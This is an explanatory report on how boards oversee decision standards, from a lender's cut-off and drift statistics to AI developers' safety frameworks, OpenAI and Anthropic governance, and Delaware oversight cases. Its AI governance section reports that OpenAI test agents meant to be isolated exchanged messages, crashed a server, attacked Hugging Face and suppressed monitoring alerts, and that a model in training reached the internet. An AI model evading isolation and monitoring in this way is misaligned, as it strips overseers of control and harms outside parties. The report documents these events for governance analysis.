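Suppose the lender expected 20% of its borrowers to be in a high-risk band, 50% in a middle band and 30% in a low-risk band, and the actual shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The high-risk band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.04. The low-risk band contributes the same amount, because both of its factors are negative. The middle band contributes nothing, so the index is about 0.08.

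By convention, a reading below 0.10 means little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 means moderate change, and one above 0.25 means action is needed. At 0.08, the lender would therefore do nothing. But if the three bands default at rates of 6%, 3% and 1%, its overall default rate has risen from 3% to 3.5%, which would breach a 3% limit and adds 600 defaults a year. The index would also be 0.08 if the shares had moved the other way, from 30%, 50% and 20% to 20%, 50% and 30%, although the lender's borrowers would then have become safer.

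*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary cut-offs for the population stability index to an example that Lewis published in 1994. Lewis did not link them to any particular size of shift or number of customers. Yurdakul and Naranjo write in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that banks use the cut-offs without reference to the rates of false alarms and misses.

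Chance moves the index much more when there are few customers. With three bands and no real change, a sample of 50 people would give a reading of 0.08 or more about 13% of the time, while a quarter's 30,000 loans would almost never do so. Potgieter and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a million samples for each case. With 50 people, ten bands and no real change, the index exceeded 0.25 in 24% of samples. With 500 people and a real shift worth 0.1 on the index, it exceeded 0.25 in 0.03% of samples.

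The false alarms in small samples are a clear fault. The result for 500 people is less damaging than it looks, because a true value of 0.1 is well below 0.25. A larger sample should confirm that. Whether a shift of that size calls for a new model depends on its effect on defaults, which the index doesn't measure.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that starts with the largest change the company will tolerate in any band's share. With a tolerance of five percentage points and the default rates above, a change in the mix could raise the lender's overall default rate by at most a quarter of a point. Directors can compare that figure with their limit on defaults, which they can't do with a reading of 0.08.

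No measure of this kind tests whether the predictions are right. In a recession, default rates might rise in every band without anyone moving between bands. The index can also move when nobody's risk has changed. For example, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that counts recent credit enquiries. If a new credit provider checks the whole population for marketing, everybody gains an enquiry and looks riskier.

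### How many files to check

Checking whether the company follows its standard is easier. The lender can confirm that it applied the cut-off by rerunning all its decisions through a separate copy of the system. People still have to read files to find faulty inputs, such as a misread payslip, and they have time for only a sample.

If 1% of files contain an error, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. As with the test complaints, a small sample without an error is therefore weak evidence that the remaining files are free of errors.

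Reviewers can read fewer files if they know which applications are likely to contain errors. If all the errors come from the 5% of applications that omit the applicant's income, and one in five of those contains an error, reading 14 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. The lender still needs a random sample of all applications to find errors that nobody suspects.

### When reviewers hide the errors they correct

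Reviewers often correct the errors they find, and a report based on the corrected results can then hide a system's decline. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and models it with a few quantities. A system gets a share *s* of its outputs right. Reviewers check *K* of every *N* outputs and catch a share *c* of the errors in those they check. The share of correct outputs after review is

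*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *K*/*N*.

Rearranging this gives the share of outputs that reviewers must check to reach a required quality. In Azevedo's example, the system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the organisation requires 80%, so reviewers must check at least 85% of outputs. The masking index is the quality after correction divided by the quality before it. If a system is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers check everything and catch 70% of errors, 90% of outputs are right after correction and the index is 1.35.

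Suppose a company uses a language model to sort 5,000 complaints a month and requires 97% of them to end up in the right category. The model is right 90% of the time, and staff correct 80% of the errors in the complaints they check, so they must check 4,375 a month. If the model's accuracy then falls by half a percentage point a month, staff can maintain 97% for ten months by checking more complaints. By then the model is right only 85% of the time and staff are checking every complaint. A report that gave only the final accuracy would show 97% throughout those ten months. The next month, accuracy would start to fall because staff would have no more complaints left to check.

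Azevedo similarly sets the time between human interventions by dividing the margin above the required quality by the rate at which quality declines. In a partly reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items, the margin is 0.064 and the decline is 0.012 per period, so interventions would be about 5.3 periods apart. The reviewer in that workflow raises quality from 62% to 90%, which gives a masking index of 1.45.

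The evidence for the model is thin. Azevedo, an independent researcher, tested it mainly on simulations that share its assumptions, so the tests could show that the formulas were consistent but not that real reviewers behave this way. Even in these simulations, one formula overestimated the time between interventions by about 20%. The model assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that separate steps fail independently and that reviewers always catch the same share of errors. Reviewers would probably tire and catch a smaller share as their workload grew, so quality would fall sooner than the model predicts. But reviewers who can pick out the doubtful cases would need to check fewer than 85% of outputs. Azevedo acknowledges most of these limits, and also that the model was not compared with strong alternative methods.

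The masking index also changes little when an already accurate system gets worse. If accuracy before correction falls from 95% to 90% while reviewers keep final accuracy at 98%, the index rises only from 1.03 to 1.09, although the system makes twice as many errors. Directors would learn more from seeing the error rates before and after correction. Azevedo also recommends recording both, and that advice doesn't depend on the rest of the theory.

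### How often to review

Suppose the lender reviews its decisions every quarter and takes six weeks to report the results. An error that starts at a random point in the quarter continues for six and a half weeks on average before the quarter ends, and for another six before the report arrives. In that time, about three months, the lender makes roughly 50,000 decisions. If the error makes 1% of them wrong, it affects 500 people.

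This assumes that the first review finds the error. With a sample of 50 files, the lender would need 2.5 reviews on average to find it, and the number of people affected would rise to about 1,250. With 300 files, the number would stay close to 500. Cutting the reporting time from six weeks to two would save four weeks. Monthly reviews with the reporting time unchanged would save about the same, but would require three times as many reviews.

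Scheduled reviews have the advantage of happening whether or not anyone suspects a problem. An EU regulation on banks' internal models, in a copy published by Lexaris, calls for validation at least once a year, while the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance leaves the frequency to each bank. To save staff time, the EU rule lets the annual validation focus on recent changes and problems found in earlier reviews. A review limited to these could miss the fall in the lender's profit per loan, since nobody had reported a problem or changed the model.

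A company can also schedule reviews after particular events, such as a new law, a new model or a 10% change in the profit on a good loan. These reviews start sooner, but only if somebody has thought of the right event. They can also miss gradual changes. If the profit falls by $5 a month, it takes 20 months to go from $400 to $300, and no single month looks unusual. As with changes to the model, the lender should measure the change from the figure the board relied on in its last approval. The profit would then be down 10%, or $40, after eight months, and the review would start.

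With either kind of schedule, the old standard stays in force if the directors postpone the review or reach no decision. If the approval has an expiry date, the standard lapses unless the board renews it. The lender's delegation already has an expiry date, but it applies only to the chief credit officer's power to move the cut-off, so the 8% stays in place indefinitely. If the approval of the 8% also expired, managers who wanted to keep it would have to make a case to the board, including the table of alternatives.

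Renewals take up board time. If a company had 30 standards whose approvals expired every year, its board would have about four to renew at each of seven meetings, and directors would soon approve them without much discussion. Approvals that expire are best kept for standards that affect many people or do harm that is hard to undo.

They also need a fallback that the board could accept. If all lending stopped when the approval lapsed, the directors would renew almost anything. A partial stop, like the one for alarms, would send only the applicants with predicted probabilities between 6% and 10% to loan officers, about 55 a day. The extra work would give managers a reason to prepare the renewal on time, and the directors could refuse it without stopping all lending.

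## Board control of safety and behaviour standards at AI developers

The board of a company that builds advanced AI models has two main decision standards to oversee. The safety framework determines when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release without extra protection. The behaviour document describes how the model should treat the people who use it. Directors have few outcomes to check the safety framework against because it mostly concerns disasters that have never happened, whereas a lender's directors learn within a year how many borrowers defaulted.

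### Safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, the framework covers biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, and the use of AI to improve AI. High capability in any of these areas requires stronger security. For biology, chemistry and cyber attacks, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model.

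*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers. It found few thresholds as precise as a lender's 8% cut-off. One of the few, set by OpenAI, applies when the company can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, without explaining how much help is meaningful.

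The standards for safeguards are even vaguer. A company could require, for example, that users defeat a safeguard in fewer than 1% of attempts, but Stelling and colleagues found no company with such a limit. Even at 1%, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 10%, but the stricter safeguard would probably refuse more legitimate questions from scientists. Choosing between the two limits is therefore a value judgement, like choosing the lender's cut-off.

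OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union, includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet only the second definition, so directors need to know which one a report uses. They also need to know what probability of severe harm the company accepts. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. A company that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year could therefore publish the same policy as one that accepts a chance of one in a million.

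### Behaviour documents

OpenAI calls its behaviour document the Model Spec, while Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. These documents take effect through training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes one method, developed at Anthropic. A model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and engineers train the model on the revised answers. A model then picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and further training makes such answers more likely. Changing one principle can alter millions of answers, but nobody can predict exactly which ones from its wording.

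On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which requires a model to understand what people want instead of following their instructions literally. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, so a board that had approved the text would still have needed test results to know which standard the models were applying.

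OpenAI could get these results by grading the old and new models' answers to the same conversations, as a company would after editing an instruction. If the grader is a language model that applies a value too loosely, and engineers also used it to train the new model, the new model will learn the same loose standard and score well. People who did not work on the training should therefore grade a sample of the answers.

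### Who approves the standards and the releases

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells the models. The foundation controls the group, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

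According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity when they decide on safety and security, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The coalition also reports that the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards and halt releases, and is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which actions need the committee's approval.

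At OpenAI, most release decisions start with an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. The leadership can reject the recommendations or, as Stelling and colleagues note, decide without the group. The board can then reverse the leadership's decision. Even before the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a release until the company resolved any safety concerns.

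The committee's power over the frameworks is less clear. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, executives and several senior officials can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight", which could mean anything from a vote to a briefing. If it means only a briefing, the committee could still block a dangerous release but might have to judge it against a framework that managers had already loosened.

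The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026, every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Two directors who had recently joined both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He evaluated advanced models for the US government and will attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

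The committee also depends on staff who assess the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic's board has a clearer role in setting the framework than in releases. Under the company's 2025 policy, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the board approved the framework and changes to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions on training and release, and sent the board their reasons and the supporting reports. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and the policy called for a way to take complaints about the officer to a director.

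Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, also received these reports, and the company consulted it on changes to the policy. The trust's greater power is choosing directors. Anthropic set it up in 2023 to eventually elect a majority of the board, so it can replace directors who neglect safety, though this is a slow way to stop a release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

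An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, whereas a lender handles thousands of applications, so a committee can look closely at each model. But a review before release comes after months of expensive training, when many people in the company are waiting for the launch. It also misses any harm the model does during development.

The frameworks published by Google DeepMind and Meta leave the directors' role unclear. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but does not specify whether Alphabet's directors belong to any of them. Meta's framework assigns the decision on a model to a leadership team. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so directors who overruled him could lose their seats.

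The companies say less about who approves their behaviour documents. CNA's report on the October rewrite mentions no vote by OpenAI's board. Directors would have little reason to approve every example in a long document that changes often. They could reserve approval of the main values and their order of priority, which determine whether a user's wishes or other people's safety come first when the two conflict. Managers could change the examples, within a cumulative limit like the one in the lender's delegation.

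### What SaferAI's scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

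One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

| | Who decides on releases | Directors' role in the framework | Board committee score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, usually advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | 90% |
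| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves the policy and receives reports | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Unspecified corporate governance bodies | None specified | 10% or less |
| Meta | A leadership team | None specified | 10% or less |

A company can score highly on this criterion and still have a weak framework. Naver's board or its risk committee makes the final decisions, but the framework barely specifies what is too dangerous, and Naver scored only 10% overall and 7% for analysing risks. Anthropic's 25% understates the outside scrutiny it had set up, because the study scored the trust separately, at 75%.

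OpenAI scored 90% for its board committee and 0% for internal audit. Its directors could overrule management, but its framework included no commitment to have auditors check what management reported to them. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit, and eight scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These gaps matter because directors who hear only from the people who want to release a model will rarely find a reason to stop them.

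The study scored what companies wrote, so it can't show how they behaved. A careful company with a short document would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises would score well. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety test report that its framework had led readers to expect. The choice of documents also affects the ranking. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

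### How the frameworks changed in 2026

The study's results for Anthropic describe a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

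The earlier frameworks contained milder clauses of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI could consider competitors' weaker safeguards when judging their own. The argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world becomes no safer. The clauses have the same weakness as a limit defined as "within one point of the current cut-off". Each company that lowers its safeguards gives the others a reason to lower theirs, so safeguards can fall to a level that no board voted for. A board that accepts the argument could still keep for itself the decision on whether a competitor's conduct justifies weaker safeguards.

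OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and kept the *Preparedness Framework*. Not For Private Gain considers the new document weaker. The new framework applies mainly to released models and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' advice, while the older one commits the company to working with outside testers. OpenAI says the new document covers its legal obligations and the older one covers practices that go beyond them. Only the new one exposes the company to fines under California law.

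OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not specify safeguards for Critical capability, its most important threshold, because the company planned to add them before any model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached it in cyber attacks. On 1 September, the company confirmed this in *Path to Astra* and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. By then the framework was 17 months old, though OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. The company had to write the safeguards when it already knew which model they would apply to.

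OpenAI acknowledged that the framework needed to change, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting it in August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. If these reviews reach the committee, they could allow it to reject specific decisions before release.

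### What OpenAI's directors knew before November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board also had the formal power to control the company. *The Optimist* (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes two occasions around the winter of 2022 when directors lacked accurate information about safety approvals. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's directors heard nothing about the test during a six-hour meeting, and one learned of it from an employee on the way out.

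In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the formal authority to replace the chief executive, but it could not sustain the decision when almost all the staff opposed it.

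Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the company's new chair, replied that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause Altman's dismissal. This finding addresses the directors' motives but does not establish whether they had received accurate information. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

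According to Hagey, Toner discovered the discrepancy by asking for evidence of the approvals. Directors could get this evidence routinely by having the people who approve safety measures send each signed decision straight to the board. Detecting the India test would have required more, such as a list of everywhere a model was in use, which directors could compare with the approvals.

### The Hugging Face attack

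OpenAI's present committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain cites Kolter's testimony from May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays to models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee influences releases. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee enforced the existing standard or imposed a stricter one.

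A review before release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages since 12 May, about 60 days before the attack. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack. The software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

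A board that met every 52 days would have held at least one meeting during those 60 days, but it would probably have heard nothing about the messages, because the staff who noticed them in May did not realise how serious they were. A rule that staff must report any communication between isolated agents would not have depended on their judgement. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

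### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家.

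On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful to customers, but it makes a model more likely to work around a restriction.

Neither the August announcement nor the Associated Press report mentions a decision by the board or its committee. The committee may have discussed these matters in private. OpenAI's November explanation leaves this possibility open, since it states that the company's conclusions about safeguards "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The public record shows two delays that the committee formally requested, but not who approved the pauses or the decision to withhold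 GPT-6.1 Astra.

Managers shouldn't need a board vote to stop dangerous work, but the board should control the restart, as with the lender's automatic stops. OpenAI said in September that training would resume when "we are confident that we have additional safeguards". If "we" meant the managers, the pauses are good evidence that the managers would give something up for safety, but weak evidence about the board, whose influence is easier to see when it refuses something managers want.

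Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A planned delay like this leaves time for a board vote, unlike an emergency stop.

### The White House accord and outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that cannot be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Of the six companies, only OpenAI had scored above 25% for a board committee in SaferAI's study, so the other five would need to make the largest changes to meet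 the accord. A new committee will have little influence if managers can release a model without its consent.

OpenAI announced its first outside assessors in November and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will test whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, though these are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

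Altman promised in September that evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

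These limits would matter less if the assessors could take their concerns straight to the committee. Its members could order managers to hand over messages or let an employee speak, and could stop the company from ending an agreement because it disliked the results.

OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. InfoCom reports that the company would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions produce a lower figure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable.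 OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code that outsiders can't check, so a company's board would need somebody independent to run the measurement.

### What California and EU law add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they manage risks from models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company like OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent owns a stake worth nearly $200 billion. Because the fine depends on what the company itself promised, its lawyers also have a reason to keep those promises vague.

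The act's whistleblowing rules help directors more. Large developers must let employees who work on serious risks report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it. This gives the board information that managers can't legally withhold, though a quarter is longer than the 60 days between the first messages among OpenAI's agents and the attack.

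The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a way to comply with the AI Act. It calls on them to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Meta declined to sign the code. For EU purposes, OpenAI gives this oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which provides the models in Europe. The Irish directors also receive material changes to OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI must publish these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. The Irish directors could refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they have no authority over how the American company trains it.

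California has also used older laws, suing OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

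OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state is suing the nonprofit as well as the company, so the case may reveal what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack.

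## What courts and supervisors require of boards

Company law determines whether directors oversaw a company properly. This is separate from how the company itself behaved, which is the issue in California's suit against OpenAI. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law applies to their directors. Delaware courts mainly consider whether directors made an honest effort to oversee the company, and seldom whether its decision standards were good. Bank supervisors examine models more closely, but in April 2026 the US agencies withdrew their guidance on what directors should do about them.

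### What a Delaware board may delegate

Section 141(a) of Delaware's company statute requires a company's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction. Because the board doesn't have to manage the business itself, it can leave almost every decision to managers, but it must keep the power to overrule them. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014) write that each director owes the company independent judgement and can't hand responsibility for decisions to a group of shareholders or defer to their wishes.

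The best-known case on boards giving away too much power is *Grimes v. Donald*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1996. DSC Communications had promised its chief executive, James Donald, a large payment if the board unreasonably interfered with his running of the company. A shareholder argued that the directors would never dare to trigger the payment by intervening, and so had in effect given up their power. The court agreed that a board can't sign away its duty to use its own judgement, but found that DSC's board had not done so, because the directors could still overrule Donald, even if this might cost the company a lot of money.

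This reasoning protects a board's formal authority but largely leaves directors to protect their real authority themselves. Suppose the hypothetical lender signs a five-year contract that requires it to apply a cut-off chosen by a vendor. The board would have no right to change its main lending standard until the contract ended, which looks like abdication. If the contract instead let the lender choose its own cut-off for a $5 million fee, the board would probably have kept its power under *Grimes*. In practice, few directors would vote to spend two months' profit to move a cut-off by a point or two.

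In 2024 Delaware's legislature loosened the rule for contracts with shareholders, so a company can now promise them a veto over some of its decisions. The change would not help a software vendor that owns no shares in the lender.

Directors don't have to check everything themselves, because Section 141(e) protects them when they rely in good faith on company records, or on information from officers, employees and outside experts. They must reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's competence, and the company must have chosen an outside expert with reasonable care. Matera warns that a board needs to reassess this reliance from time to time. A board that adopts an AI system, delegates all oversight of it and never returns to the subject may get little protection from the section.

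Directors can rely on experts more for some parts of a decision standard than for others. The lender's directors can rely on a statistician for the accuracy of the default predictions and on the finance department for the cost of a default. But nobody has professional expertise in how much the lender should care about the 9,300 people who would have repaid but would be turned away by a 6% cut-off. The directors have to decide that themselves, though experts can inform them.

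### The duty of oversight

A board must still monitor the work it delegates. Allen (1996), head of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, described this duty in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, when he approved the settlement of a shareholder suit. Caremark was a healthcare company that had paid heavy penalties over illegal payments to doctors. Allen thought the case against its directors was weak. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that he called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

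In a *Caremark* claim, shareholders can argue either that the directors never set up a system for bringing important information to the board, or that they had one but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a serious warning (a "red flag").

Both forms require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. Shareholders who want money from directors therefore usually have to prove disloyalty. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that a bad-faith failure to oversee the company counts as disloyalty.

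Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the loss belongs to the company and its board would normally decide whether to sue. To take over that decision, shareholders must show that at least half the directors could not make it impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. They must show this with specific facts before they can question any witness, and they depend heavily on the board papers the company must give them. Most well-known rulings come from this early stage, when the judge assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true.

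Suppose the vendor's software counts missing incomes as zero and therefore refuses older applicants so often that the lender breaks the law on age discrimination. If the directors never tried to set up a way to hear about such problems, shareholders could use the first form of the claim. If the directors received a regulator's letter about the violation and knowingly let it continue because a repair would be expensive, shareholders could use the second form. If the directors ordered a repair and it failed, they would probably be safe, since Delaware courts do not generally treat a failed remedy as bad faith.

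### What the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing lacked

In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products. It also laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders, according to the law firm WSGR. A shareholder sued the directors. Hunton's *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* recounts his allegations that the board had never received reports on the company's breaches of food safety law, and that none of the minutes he cited suggested that it had ever discussed food safety.

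In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit that the Court of Chancery had dismissed. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time on its agenda for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company pointed to its safety manuals and government inspections of its plants, but the court rejected this defense because neither brought information to the directors. The court gave great weight to food safety being "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

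Two years later the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim to proceed over Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not regularly discuss it, and managers decided when to report on it. The shareholders also alleged that after the first crash the directors had treated the matter as a public relations problem and left the aircraft flying. The court let them pursue both forms of the claim. Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and had to create an Aerospace Safety Committee and have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

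A second Boeing case soon let the court judge a board that had everything its predecessor lacked. In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused door opening, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries to seven passengers and a crew member. Workers had removed four bolts so that others could repair faulty rivets, and had not reinstalled them. Shareholders sued again. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand the liability of directors whose company fails again after reforms.

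Zurn (2026) dismissed the claim in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August. The new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

| | Blue Bell before 2015 | Boeing before the crashes | Boeing before the blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | None for food safety | None for aircraft safety | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Agenda | No regular discussion | No regular discussion | Safety at every board meeting |
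| Reporting line | No rule that managers must report | Managers chose what to report | Regular reports, with serious incidents due within 24 hours where practicable |
| Result | Claim went ahead | Claim went ahead, then settled | Claim dismissed |

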